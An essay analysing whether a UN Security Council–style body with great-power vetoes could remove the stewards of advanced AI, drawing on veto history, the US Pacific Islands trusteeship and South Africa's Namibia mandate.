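# Councils with great-power vetoes as the bodies that remove stewards of advanced AI

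## What it means to give a council with vetoes the power to remove an AI steward

On the United Nations Security Council, any one of five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision that the other fourteen members support. The Council is the closest thing the world has to an authority that can give orders to governments, so it is an obvious model for a body that could remove whoever controls the most capable AI systems if they prove unfit. No institution does this today. Whether such a council could do it depends mostly on states and voting rules, so eighty years of diplomacy provide relevant evidence.

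Suppose an international agency runs the most capable AI systems for everyone. It decides who gets how much computing time and which requests the systems refuse. After some years, its engineers leak logs that appear to show that, for months, one great power has had early warning of flaws in its computer networks and first sight of new drug designs, while its rivals have had slower and worse answers. The agency denies everything. Fifteen states meet to vote on dismissing it and handing the systems to a successor. Thirteen vote in favour and one abstains, but the great power that received the better answers vetoes the dismissal, so the agency stays in charge.

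No such agency exists, but in the story it is a steward, meaning a person, company, agency or state that holds and directs advanced AI on behalf of others. A steward with legal duties to those others is a trustee. The people it acts for are the beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Removal means ending the steward's authority against its will, which is different from letting a fixed term run out or blocking a single decision. A veto is one member's power to block a decision that the others support. A state that holds a veto and gains from keeping a particular steward in place is that steward's patron.

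The default is what happens to the steward's authority if the council cannot agree. In the story, the agency keeps its authority by default, so a single veto is enough to prevent its removal. If the founding treaty had instead given the agency a five-year mandate that lapsed unless the council renewed it, a single veto could have ended its authority. In a similar case in 1996, the United States vetoed the reappointment of the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom every other Council member supported, as Security Council Report recounts in *The Veto* (2015). Because a Secretary-General's term expires on its own, the United States did not need a majority against him. A removal body can make two errors, wrongful retention (keeping a bad steward) and wrongful removal (dismissing a good one), and the default largely determines which of them a veto will produce.

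Even if an AI steward acts for everyone, a smaller body, such as a council of fifteen states, has to decide whether to remove it, because eight billion people cannot act as one party. They have no common electorate and no court in which they could sue jointly, and few of them could judge a dispute about an AI system's logs. The UN General Assembly is the nearest thing to a meeting of humanity, with one vote for each member state, but its delegates speak for governments and it cannot undo a Security Council veto. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto, but according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), this guarantees only a public debate. The members of any smaller body that acts for the beneficiaries will also have interests of their own.

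### How the Council votes

Five of the UN Security Council's fifteen members are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a decision on anything except procedure needs "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

Read literally, this means that all five permanent members must vote yes. But as early as 29 April 1946, the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain, and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. The Soviet delegate said that this should set no precedent, but an abstention by a permanent member has counted as concurrence ever since.

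Someone counting the votes on a removal would therefore work in this order:

1. Is the question procedural? If so, nine votes carry it and no member has a veto.
2. If it is not, are there nine votes in favour? With eight or fewer the draft fails, and nobody needs a veto.
3. If there are nine or more, did any permanent member vote against? One such vote defeats the draft. Abstentions do no harm beyond failing to add to the nine.

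Under these voting rules, the ten elected members could remove a steward even if all five great powers abstained. A no vote from one great power, such as France, would block a removal even if the other fourteen members supported it. Any seven members, permanent or elected, could also block a removal by not voting for it, because the remaining eight votes would not be enough.

The exemption for procedure matters more than it may seem, since it gets a case into the room. When the Council met in September 2026 to vote on a panel of experts monitoring sanctions against Iran, Russia objected to the agenda item itself, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* relates. The meeting went ahead, and Russia and China then vetoed the draft. A patron on a removal council with the same rules would be in a similar position: unable to prevent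 a hearing on the steward's conduct, and able to prevent any result. (Article 27(3) also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain in certain votes, a duty that the permanent members have honoured only now and then.)

Permanent members of the UN Security Council often block a draft resolution by threatening to vote against it, so its sponsors never bring it to a vote. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, calls this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto. Few records of these vetoes exist, because sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. Similar threats could protect an AI steward for years without any council member voting to keep it.

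### Why the great powers got a veto

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block a decision, which led to gridlock. *Living with the Veto* (Security Council Report, 2026) explains that the major powers and several other states therefore saw limiting the veto to five states as progress. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that permanent members could veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, an arrangement known as the "Yalta formula".

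Smaller states opposed the veto at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where delegates wrote the UN Charter. Some argued that it violated the sovereign equality of states. Others feared that a fixed list of permanent members would leave the organisation unable to adapt when power shifted. Opponents also objected to extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes, which would not involve sending troops.

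China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sponsored the conference, defended the veto in a joint statement that France later supported. They argued that, given the state of the world, no one could expect the permanent members to accept a duty to act on a matter as serious as international peace because of "a decision in which they had not concurred". Their own forces might have to carry out the Council's orders. Another reason was the memory of the League of Nations, which had faltered without American membership. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also report that "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

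The argument for giving the great powers a veto is about enforcement and participation. Delegates at San Francisco had to believe only that the UN would fail without the five permanent members, not that the five were wise or impartial. This serious argument carries over to AI fairly well, and so does the worry about a fixed list of members. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, so any one of the five can block the abolition of the veto. A treaty that named the leading AI powers of 2026 as permanent members would likewise be hard to correct in 2040.

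### How the five have used it

From 1946 to the end of 2025, the permanent members of the UN Security Council cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. Security Council Report breaks the vetoes down by country, using a count by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote the standard work on the Council's procedure.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | Notable uses |
|---|---|---|
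| Soviet Union / Russia | 155 | Applications for UN membership during the Cold War; 18 drafts on Syria since 2011 |
| United States | 94 | None before 1970; most often drafts that it judged harmful to Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | Southern Africa in the 1960s to 1980s; none since 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, every one of them together with Russia |
| France | 18 | Southern Africa in the 1970s and 1980s; none since 1989 |

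The column adds up to 318. Members cast the other two vetoes, including the one against Boutros-Ghali, in private meetings about choosing a Secretary-General, and the official communiqués did not identify who cast them.

Use of the veto has risen sharply. Vetoes stopped 30 drafts between 1990 and 2014, a little over one a year, and 37 between 2015 and 2024, nearly four a year. The Syrian war accounts for 14 of the 37, but the yearly rate still roughly doubled if Syria is left out of both periods. Vetoes stopped seven drafts in 2024 alone, the most since 1986. In 2025 there were four vetoes, two by the United States on the war in Gaza and two by Russia on amendments to a text about Ukraine.

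At least three more drafts failed in 2026. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a text on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran was blockading. Lederer and Amiri reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026) that the sponsors had repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that the two countries would abstain. The draft received eleven votes in favour and two abstentions, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The September draft on the Iran sanctions panel failed by the same margin.

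The third veto, on 30 October, shows how a default can produce an outcome that neither side proposed. The United States had proposed to end the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara in April 2027 and to endorse Moroccan sovereignty over the territory, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia's own draft would have extended the mission for a year. It got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, too few to pass even without an American veto. The mandate therefore ran out the next day (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*), although both drafts would have kept the mission going for at least six months.

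Many of the vetoes in this record shielded Israel, the Syrian government or Iran rather than the state that cast them. The patron and steward in the opening story have the same relationship. The totals cannot show whether the shielded party was also the one most in need of restraint, so one has to look at individual cases.

### The Council and AI so far

The Council has no power over any AI steward as such and has not tried to acquire any. It has only discussed AI. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025.

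France called the meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The permanent members disagreed widely. France wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue between governments should rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position from the United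 States, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

The Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). On 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for AI risk with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither step gave anyone authority over a developer. *Aware but Unwired*, published that September by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concluded that even a dedicated subsidiary body on AI would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. A power to remove stewards would require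 much more agreement among them.

### Two claims to test

Supporters of a council with vetoes can argue that only a body that includes the great powers can enforce a removal. Advanced AI runs on chips in buildings on some state's territory, within reach of its police and its power grid. A dismissed steward that keeps the passwords and the guards still controls the system. If the host state is a great power and opposes the dismissal, no council vote will change who runs the machines. On this view the veto does little harm, since the state would have refused to carry out the removal anyway.

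The opposing argument is that such a council will protect the worst stewards. It can dismiss a steward that serves everyone equally badly, because no permanent member has a reason to protect it. But if a steward tilts its systems towards a permanent member, that member has a reason to keep it, and the greater the tilt, the more embarrassment the member will accept to do so. A steward could deliberately secure its position this way. States without a permanent seat can also take part in the bargain if they have an ally with one.

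How much the veto matters depends on what has gone wrong. At the September meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A steward that is losing control of its systems endangers its patron too, so even the patron may vote to dismiss it if it believes the evidence. If the steward is concentrating power on the patron's behalf, the patron has no such reason to dismiss it and can veto its removal.

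Both claims can be true. Past cases can help test the first, since they show what happened when a great power opposed a removal. They can also help test the second, since they show whom the veto-holders chose to save from removal.

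## The United States as trustee of the Pacific Islands, 1947 to 1994

The closest precedent for a trustee under a council with vetoes is the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, or Micronesia. The United States governed it from 1947 under an agreement with the UN Security Council, and the last part of it left the trusteeship in 1994. Prince (1989), in *The United States, The United Nations, and Micronesia*, reports that the territory had more than 2,000 islands in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana groups, with a total land area of only 700 square miles and about 164,000 inhabitants in 1986, who were the beneficiaries of the trust. The United States had a permanent seat on the Council and a veto, so it did not need another member to protect its position as trustee.

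### Why the United States chose a strategic area

Before the Second World War, Japan governed the islands under a League of Nations mandate, which entrusted a former enemy colony to a state that was to run it for the good of its people. American forces captured the islands during the war. The US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wanted to annex them, arguing that "they are not colonies; they are outposts". But the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, feared that the Soviet Union would use an American annexation as a precedent for its own.

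In February 1945 the War and Navy Departments suggested designating some trust territories as strategic and having the Security Council oversee them instead of the General Assembly, so that the United States could protect its interests there with a veto. This account comes from Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini Atoll, in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Sixteen Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Meeting* (1987). Weisgall was arguing his clients' case, but Prince, a law professor, also concludes that the strategic trust let the United States avoid annexation while keeping as much control as possible.

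The UN Charter, which delegates drew up at San Francisco, allows a trusteeship agreement to designate part or all of a territory as a strategic area (Article 82). Under Article 83, the Security Council exercises every UN function in such an area, including approving the agreement and any later "alteration or amendment". In ordinary trust territories those functions belonged to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In both kinds of territory, the trustee had to promote the inhabitants' advancement and lead them towards self-government or independence. On political, economic, social and educational matters, the Security Council was to use the help of the Trusteeship Council, a separate UN body divided equally between states that governed trust territories and states that did not.

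In January 1946 the US government had still not decided to use these articles. Byrnes (1946), in *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, asked for the president's permission to say that the islands might come under either kind of trusteeship. According to a State Department memorandum from that June, quoted by the telegram's editors, a strategic agreement needed seven of the Security Council's then eleven votes, including those of all the permanent members. An ordinary agreement needed two thirds of the General Assembly and could pass even if a great power opposed it.

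The strategic route was therefore riskier for a state that wanted approval, because the Soviet Union could block it. The United States took that risk, and in return it would never have to answer to the Assembly. In November 1946, President Truman announced that he would submit to the Council a draft of the terms on which his government was "prepared to place those islands under trusteeship" (Truman Library, 1946).

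The risk was smaller than it looks, because American forces would still have held the islands if the Council had rejected the draft. According to Prince, John Foster Dulles, then a US delegate, warned the General Assembly that the United States would continue its occupation if the UN did not accept its proposals. A Soviet veto would have left the islanders with the same rulers but removed the rulers' legal duties to them.

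### A Charter with no way to dismiss a trustee

The Charter deliberately has no procedure for removing a trustee, whether from a strategic area or any other territory. When diplomats drafted the League's mandate system after the First World War, one proposal would have let the League correct breaches and replace the governing state. The drafters left it out, saying that governments would not invest in a territory they might lose at any time.

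Prince recounts that the idea came up again twice in 1945. China suggested to the other great powers that the General Assembly or the Security Council should be able to act if a trustee broke its agreement. The states that expected to hold trusts opposed the proposal, and it never reached the drafts. Egypt then proposed in open debate that the Assembly should have the power to end a trust, citing the League's failure to act on Japan's violations of its mandate over these same Pacific islands. Opponents replied that states were putting territories into the system voluntarily and would not do so on such terms. They added that the UN could deal with an abusive trustee case by case, if necessary by treating the abuse as a threat to peace. The Security Council would have to take that last step, so a trustee with a permanent seat could veto it.

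In 1947 Poland proposed that the new agreement record that Japan had violated its mandate and so forfeited it. The United States accepted the wording, but Australia's delegate objected that a breach does not in itself amount to forfeiture. The final text, in the UN Security Council's *Trusteeship of Strategic Areas* (1947), records only that Japan had "ceased to exercise any authority in these islands" as a result of the war. Military force removed Japan, the only steward ever to lose Micronesia against its will.

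### The vote on the consent clause

According to the same document, the United States received "full powers of administration, legislation, and jurisdiction" over the territory. It could build bases and station troops there, whereas the League had required its mandated territories to stay demilitarised. It could also close any area for security reasons and decide how far UN supervision applied there. In return, it had to protect the inhabitants' health, guard them against the loss of their land, and develop their self-government.

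Article 15 of the agreement barred any alteration, amendment or termination "without the consent of the Administering Authority", which was the United States. It was therefore a consent clause, a term that prevents a founding agreement from being changed or ended unless the steward agrees.

The UN Security Council debated the draft article by article at its *124th meeting*, on 2 April 1947. Britain wanted to delete four words that allowed the United States to favour its own companies in the islands. Warren Austin, the American representative, opposed the change but said he would not vote against it. His government was a party to the agreement as well as a member of the Council, so it would be "sitting on both sides of the table", and using a veto there did not seem ethical to him. He also reminded the other members that the United States might have to withdraw its offer.

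The Security Council later turned to a Soviet proposal to replace Article 15 with a text that would let the Council alter or end the agreement by its own decision. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, said that the American draft restricted the Council's rights. Austin answered that an agreement needs two parties, and that under the Soviet text the trustee would not know "from one day to the next where he stood". He repeated that he would abstain and that the United States might withdraw. Belgium agreed that no contract can change without the consent of those who made it. Gromyko replied that everyone accepted the Council's right to approve and amend the draft now, so it was hard to see why it should have fewer rights later.

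| Proposal, 2 April 1947 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British amendment: no commercial preference for the United States | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Soviet amendment: the Council can alter or end the trust | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Polish amendment: change or termination only "as provided by the Charter" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Article 15 as the United States drafted it | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| The whole agreement | 11 | 0 | 0 |

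Even Poland voted against the Soviet text. Poland's own compromise would have left the question of termination open, since the Charter did not mention it, and Britain complained that this would lead to endless argument. The Soviet Union could have vetoed Article 15 or the whole agreement, but it abstained on the article and voted for the agreement. Prince notes that Gromyko had earlier acknowledged the "incomparably greater sacrifices" that the United States had made in the war against Japan.

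Australia's delegate, Colonel Hodgson, thought the consent clause was no different from a veto. The United States could block any Council decision, so it would have to agree to every change whichever text passed, and he called the Soviet amendment absurd for that reason. Quo Tai-chi of China, who was presiding, noticed the flaw in this argument. The Soviet text assumed that a decision would need the American vote, but Austin had just said that the United States would not cast a veto in the matter. If it kept to that position in later years, the Council could end the trust over its objections under the Soviet text. A veto therefore protects a trustee as well as a consent clause does only if the trustee is willing to vote in its own case.

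Austin seems to have understood this. He asked the members to imagine a state whose trusteeship could end at any moment "unless it saw fit to exercise a veto", and said that his government did not wish to be in that position. With a consent clause, a trustee can abstain on principle without risking its trusteeship, so it never has to cast an embarrassing vote against its own dismissal.

Austin's promise also conceded less than it appeared to. Among the permanent members, Britain and China voted against the Soviet amendment, Britain voted against the Polish one, and France voted against the British one. None of the amendments received the seven votes it needed, so no veto decided the outcome. But if they had received those votes, at least one permanent member other than the United States would still have vetoed each of them.

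### Supervision and the nuclear tests

In 1949 the Security Council handed most of its supervisory work to the Trusteeship Council. According to *Article 83*, the United Nations' official digest of practice under that article, most members of the Security Council's expert committee had wanted the Trusteeship Council to do all the routine work, such as reading the trustee's annual reports, receiving petitions and sending visiting missions. Two members had wanted the Security Council to keep all of it and ask for help case by case.

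Austin put the American case at the UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Fifteenth Meeting* (1949). The Trusteeship Council had specialist staff and dealt with the same questions in other territories every day, while the Security Council had no facilities for them. The Security Council would keep decisions on security and "ultimate responsibility" for everything else. It adopted this plan on 7 March.

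The Trusteeship Council decides by majority, without vetoes. By supporting the plan, the United States gave up its veto over everyday supervision, and the Soviet Union lost its veto too. This exchange favored the United States, which had more friends than critics. Forty years later, Prince could find no sign that the Security Council had ever acted on the Trusteeship Council's reports. The Security Council passed no resolution on the islands between March 1949 and December 1990.

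In 1947, Britain proposed an amendment asking the United States to notify the Security Council, with reasons if possible, each time it used its power to close an area. Britain withdrew the amendment when Austin promised that the United States would give notice. The United States closed Eniwetok Atoll in 1947 and Bikini some years later, and notified the Council each time. According to the United Nations digest, the Council considered neither closure.

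The closures were for nuclear weapons tests. Between July 1946 and August 1958 the United States set off 67 nuclear explosions in the Marshall Islands, nearly all of them at these two atolls. All but the first two, at Bikini in July 1946, took place under the trusteeship, beginning at Eniwetok in April 1948. The largest was the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, at about 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, where people suffered burns and radiation sickness before American ships evacuated them.

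In April 1954 a group of Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations for an immediate end to the nuclear tests or, if the United States considered further tests absolutely necessary, for safety precautions and compensation. They also protested the loss of land. The US government expressed regret for the injuries. In July the Trusteeship Council recommended that the United States take the requested precautions if it thought more tests necessary for world peace and security, but did not ask it to stop. The Marshallese petitioned again in 1956, with a similar result, and the tests went on for two more years.

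This is about as hard a case as a supervisory body could face, because the trustee had a duty to protect the inhabitants' health and land while it was exploding hydrogen bombs there. But the American veto played no visible part in what happened. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a draft resolution on Southern Rhodesia. By then the trusteeship was almost 23 years old, and the last nuclear test in the islands had taken place more than 11 years earlier.

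Critics of the United States seem to have lacked the votes, though other members may have held back because they expected a veto. Only the Soviet Union had supported giving the Council a power to end the trust, and in 1954 the petitioners could not get a recommendation to halt the tests even from a body in which no state had a veto. A council without vetoes would probably have kept this trustee too, at least in the 1950s.

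### Leaving without the Security Council

By the 1980s the territory had divided into four parts. The Northern Mariana Islands had chosen to become a commonwealth under American sovereignty. The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau had each negotiated a compact of free association, under which they would govern themselves while the United States kept extensive rights over their defence.

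In May 1986 the Trusteeship Council voted three to one that the United States had satisfactorily met its obligations and that it was appropriate to end the trust. France, Britain and the United States voted in favour, the Soviet Union voted against, and China did not take part. The United States had voted to approve its own record as trustee, nearly forty years after Austin refused to sit on both sides of the table, though the resolution would have passed two to one without its vote.

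According to *To the Editor in Chief* (Clark 1987), the United States then informed the UN Secretary-General on 23 October of the dates on which the new arrangements would take effect in three of the four territories, without mentioning the trusteeship. On 3 November President Reagan proclaimed that the trusteeship agreement was "no longer in effect" for those three. The United States did not send the proclamation to the UN until April 1987, in an annual report. It never asked the Security Council for approval.

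As recently as April 1986, a State Department official told Congress that the United States would take the termination of the trusteeship to the Trusteeship Council and then to the Security Council. The government later changed this plan, for a reason Prince finds "rather obvious". In the Security Council, the Soviet Union could attack the record of forty years of American rule and then veto the termination. Government lawyers told an American court that the executive branch expected the Soviet Union to frustrate the new agreements.

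The legal case for this was weak. The Charter does not mention termination, but it requires the Council to approve any alteration of a strategic agreement, and removing three territories out of four is hard to describe as anything but an alteration. In 1947, while opposing the Soviet amendment, Austin had also said that "no amendment or termination can take place without the approval of the Security Council". The Justice Department now suggested that he might have misspoken. Clark calls the department's reading of the debate a complete distortion, because Austin had argued only that the Council could not end the trust *alone*.

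The islanders injured by the tests had a direct interest in the dispute because many were suing the United States for compensation, and the compact with the Marshall Islands included a provision ending those suits. Clark reports a suspicion that the government had hurried the exit for this reason. When Weisgall raised the legality of the exit before the UN Trusteeship Council in May 1987, the American representative replied that the question was no longer before the Council.

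Some of the former beneficiaries, however, wanted the trusteeship to end. The government of the Federated States declared that its people would "no longer be the wards of any nation". It argued that the Security Council had accepted the termination by not objecting, which Clark found startling. By August 1989, thirteen states had recognised the new country, including Japan, Australia and China. An American judge concluded that the trusteeship in the Marshall Islands had ended in effect, though not in law. The United States controlled the territory and its new partners agreed with it, so the lack of a Security Council vote made little practical difference.

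The United States had wanted a body that could change nothing without American consent, but the same rule also required Soviet consent. In 1986, Washington feared a reverse veto, meaning a veto that stops a council from ending a measure it once adopted. Such a veto would have kept the United States in office as trustee, at least on paper, against its own wishes and those of most of the people it governed.

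That veto never came. In January 1990 the Soviet Union was still voting against the American position in the Trusteeship Council, opposing a mission to observe a vote in Palau. By June, according to a later volume of the United Nations digest, the Trusteeship Council could adopt a resolution on that mission's report without a vote. On 22 December the Security Council adopted Resolution 683, which declared the trusteeship over for the three territories. Fourteen members voted in favour, including the Soviet Union, and Cuba voted against. Improved relations between the two great powers had more to do with the result than any change in the islands.

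The elected governor of the Northern Marianas asked the Security Council to wait before ending the trusteeship. His government disagreed with the United States about how much authority Washington would have over the islands afterward. The dispute was already serious in 1987, when the islands' representatives asked the Trusteeship Council for a Security Council decision, but only on certain understandings. The Security Council went ahead in 1990. The governor's objection did not delay the decision, although a Soviet objection could have delayed it for years.

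Palau took longer because its voters could also block the process. Its 1979 constitution restricted nuclear weapons, so a compact that let in American nuclear ships needed more than a simple majority, and repeated referendums fell short. Else Hammerich, a member of the European Parliament who observed the December 1986 referendum, told the UN Trusteeship Council that the voting was mostly fair but the campaign was not. Palau's government had pressed civil servants to campaign for a yes vote, and a speaker told one village that it would get no electricity if it voted no. Palauans approved the compact in 1993, after a constitutional amendment lowered the threshold. The compact took effect on 1 October 1994, and the Security Council ended the last part of the trusteeship that November.

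### What the veto added

The UN approved eleven trusteeship agreements, and all of them required the trustee's consent to any change, so the requirement was not a special privilege of the United States. The table shows how the Pacific Islands trusteeship differed from the other ten.

| | Ordinary trust territories | Pacific Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Body with final responsibility | General Assembly | Security Council |
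| Could it end the trust without the trustee's consent? | No | No |
| Could it pass a resolution criticising the trustee if the trustee voted no? | Yes | No, because the trustee had a veto |
| Could one other state stop the trustee from leaving? | No | Yes, if it was a permanent member |

The consent clause alone meant that the United States could not lawfully be dismissed as trustee. The strategic designation protected it from criticism it might otherwise have faced in the General Assembly as former colonies joined the UN and the majority there turned against colonial rule. The designation also let the four other permanent members of the Security Council veto an end to the trusteeship. If the Council had ever tried to treat American conduct in the islands as a threat to peace, the United States could have vetoed that. But Britain and France could have done the same for the ordinary trust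 territories they governed in Africa, because this protection came with a permanent seat, whichever body supervised the territory.

No UN trustee ever lost its position against its will. The General Assembly ended ten of the eleven trusts by resolution, each stated to be "in agreement with the Administering Authority", as Weisgall told the UN Trusteeship Council. The Security Council ended the eleventh with American support. The Assembly's lack of vetoes therefore made no difference to removal. Its members could press a trustee to leave, but the trustee decided whether and when to ask for the trust to end.

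Taking the vetoes out of the council that removes AI stewards would therefore achieve little if the treaty also had a clause requiring the steward's consent. It is hard to refuse such a clause to a steward that already has the systems. Austin won Article 15 partly by saying that the United States might withdraw its offer, and the other members knew that American forces would stay in the islands if it did. A government or company already running the most capable AI could bargain the same way.

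Italy, unlike other trustees, did not set its own terms. It had renounced its colony of Somaliland in the peace treaty of 1947, and when the victorious powers could not agree on the territory's future, the General Assembly decided. It gave Somaliland back to Italy as a trustee for ten years, after which the territory would become independent. Prince thinks a trustee drafting its own agreement would probably never have accepted such a deadline. Italy no longer had a claim to the territory, so it could not threaten to keep it.

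## South Africa and South West Africa: a trustee dismissed on paper and protected by others' vetoes

South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, from the First World War until 1990. It held the territory under a League of Nations mandate and never became a UN trustee, because it refused to sign the kind of agreement that the United States signed for the Pacific islands. In 1966 the UN General Assembly ended the mandate because South Africa had broken its terms. This is the one clear case of an international body dismissing a state that held a territory in trust. South Africa ignored the decision and stayed for another 23 years, and for much of that time three permanent members of the Security Council shielded it from sanctions.

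### A mandate that outlived its supervisor

South African troops took South West Africa from Germany in 1915, and the League gave South Africa a mandate over it in 1920. *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, sets out the mandate's terms and recounts the long dispute over them. South Africa could govern the territory under its own laws as if it were part of South Africa, but it had to treat the well-being of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilisation". It also had to send the League's Council a yearly report, which a permanent commission examined.

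The mandate contained no procedure for dismissing the trustee. South Africa later argued that the League could never have dismissed it. The League's Council needed unanimity, and a state with a special interest in a question could sit as a member while the Council discussed it, so a trustee could have vetoed its own removal. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, president of the International Court of Justice, replied in 1971 that such a veto would "reduce the whole system of mandates to mockery". As far as the Court knew, no trustee had ever used one.

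When the League dissolved in 1946, the UN invited every state with a mandate to turn it into a trusteeship. Every state except South Africa did so or offered its territories independence. South Africa asked to absorb South West Africa instead, and the General Assembly refused. South Africa stopped sending reports to the UN in 1949 because it saw no "real benefit" in them. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate was still in force and that the Assembly had inherited the League's supervisory role. UN negotiators offered a system no stricter than the League's, but after thirteen years of talks South Africa still would not accept any UN supervision.

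South Africa's main argument was that its duty to report had ended with the League. The Court pointed out that South Africa's right to govern came from the same mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, the right had lapsed too. South Africa then relied on conquest, long occupation and what it said were the wishes of the inhabitants. In 1971 it told the Court that no law prevented it from annexing the territory.

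An AI steward could make the same argument if the organisation supervising it dissolved or lost its main members. A founding treaty could guard against this by naming a successor to that organisation. The League's founders named none, and the Court did not settle who the successor was until 1950.

### The General Assembly ends the mandate

Ethiopia and Liberia, two former members of the League, sued South Africa over its conduct in the territory. On 18 July 1966 the Court held that individual states had no right of their own to demand that a trustee carry out its duties, because that was a matter between the trustee and the League. The inhabitants could not sue either, so the judgment left them without a court that would hear their case.

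The UN General Assembly acted three months later, on 27 October, in Resolution 2145, *Question of South West Africa*. It declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations and had "in fact, disavowed the Mandate". It terminated the mandate, denied that South Africa had any other right to govern the territory, and placed the territory under the direct responsibility of the UN. The resolution passed by 114 votes to two, with three abstentions. South Africa and Portugal, which still had colonies in Africa, voted against. Britain, France and Malawi abstained, and the United States voted in favour.

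No state could veto the decision, but the Assembly had no means to enforce it. In 1967 it created a council to govern the territory, which South Africa refused to let in. Only the Security Council could order other states to act.

At first the Security Council also pressed South Africa to leave. In March 1969 it called on South Africa to withdraw immediately, and in August it set a deadline of 4 October, which South Africa did not meet. In January 1970, in Resolution 276, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and everything it had done on Namibia's behalf since the termination of its mandate invalid. Britain and France abstained on all three resolutions, although either could have vetoed them. In July the Council asked the International Court what legal consequences followed for other states, the only advisory opinion it has ever requested.

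### How the Court justified the dismissal

South Africa tried to stop the case by challenging the Security Council's vote to request it. Two permanent members, Britain and the Soviet Union, had abstained, so the resolution lacked the "concurring votes" of all five that the Charter requires. The International Court of Justice answered that the Council's members had long accepted that an abstention did not block a resolution, and that a permanent member that wanted to block one "has only to cast a negative vote". If the Court had read the Charter literally, Resolution 276 would have failed too, and South Africa's patrons could have protected it by abstaining.

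The harder question was how anyone could end a mandate that had no provision for ending it. The Court reasoned that a mandate was a kind of treaty. Under general international law, a party can end a treaty if another party commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The Assembly had found that South Africa had done both. Because this right comes from general law, it applies even if the treaty doesn't mention it. South Africa would have had to show that the mandate system excluded the right.

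South Africa argued that the League had no power to revoke a mandate, pointing to a proposal for replacing trustees that the League's founders had left out. The Court found that President Wilson's draft contained no general power of revocation because it assumed that one existed, and that the founders had dropped a special right of appeal for the inhabitants. The Court also quoted a 1918 pamphlet by Jan Smuts, who as prime minister of South Africa in 1946 led the government that asked to absorb the territory. The pamphlet proposed that, after flagrant and prolonged abuse, the League might go as far as "removing the mandate and entrusting it to some other State". The Court acknowledged that Smuts had been writing about other territories but thought the same principle applied.

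The judges also rejected the argument that the League would have needed South Africa's agreement to revoke the mandate. Revocation could only follow a serious breach, and "the consent of the wrongdoer to such a form of termination cannot be required". This does not necessarily defeat a consent clause like the one in the Pacific trust agreement, because the mandate did not mention termination. A trustee with such a clause could argue that the parties had excluded the general right to terminate for breach, and its opponents could quote the sentence about the wrongdoer, but the Court did not have to decide between these arguments.

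South Africa asked to present evidence that it governed in good faith and proposed a plebiscite on whether the inhabitants preferred South African or UN rule. The Court refused both requests. Earlier judgments had already established that South Africa rejected supervision and sent no reports. Its apartheid laws were public, and its motives did not matter. A case about whether South African rule had left people better or worse off would have been much harder to settle. For an AI steward, a duty to open its logs to inspectors could serve the same purpose as the duty to report, because a refusal is far easier to prove than a subtle bias in its systems' behavior.

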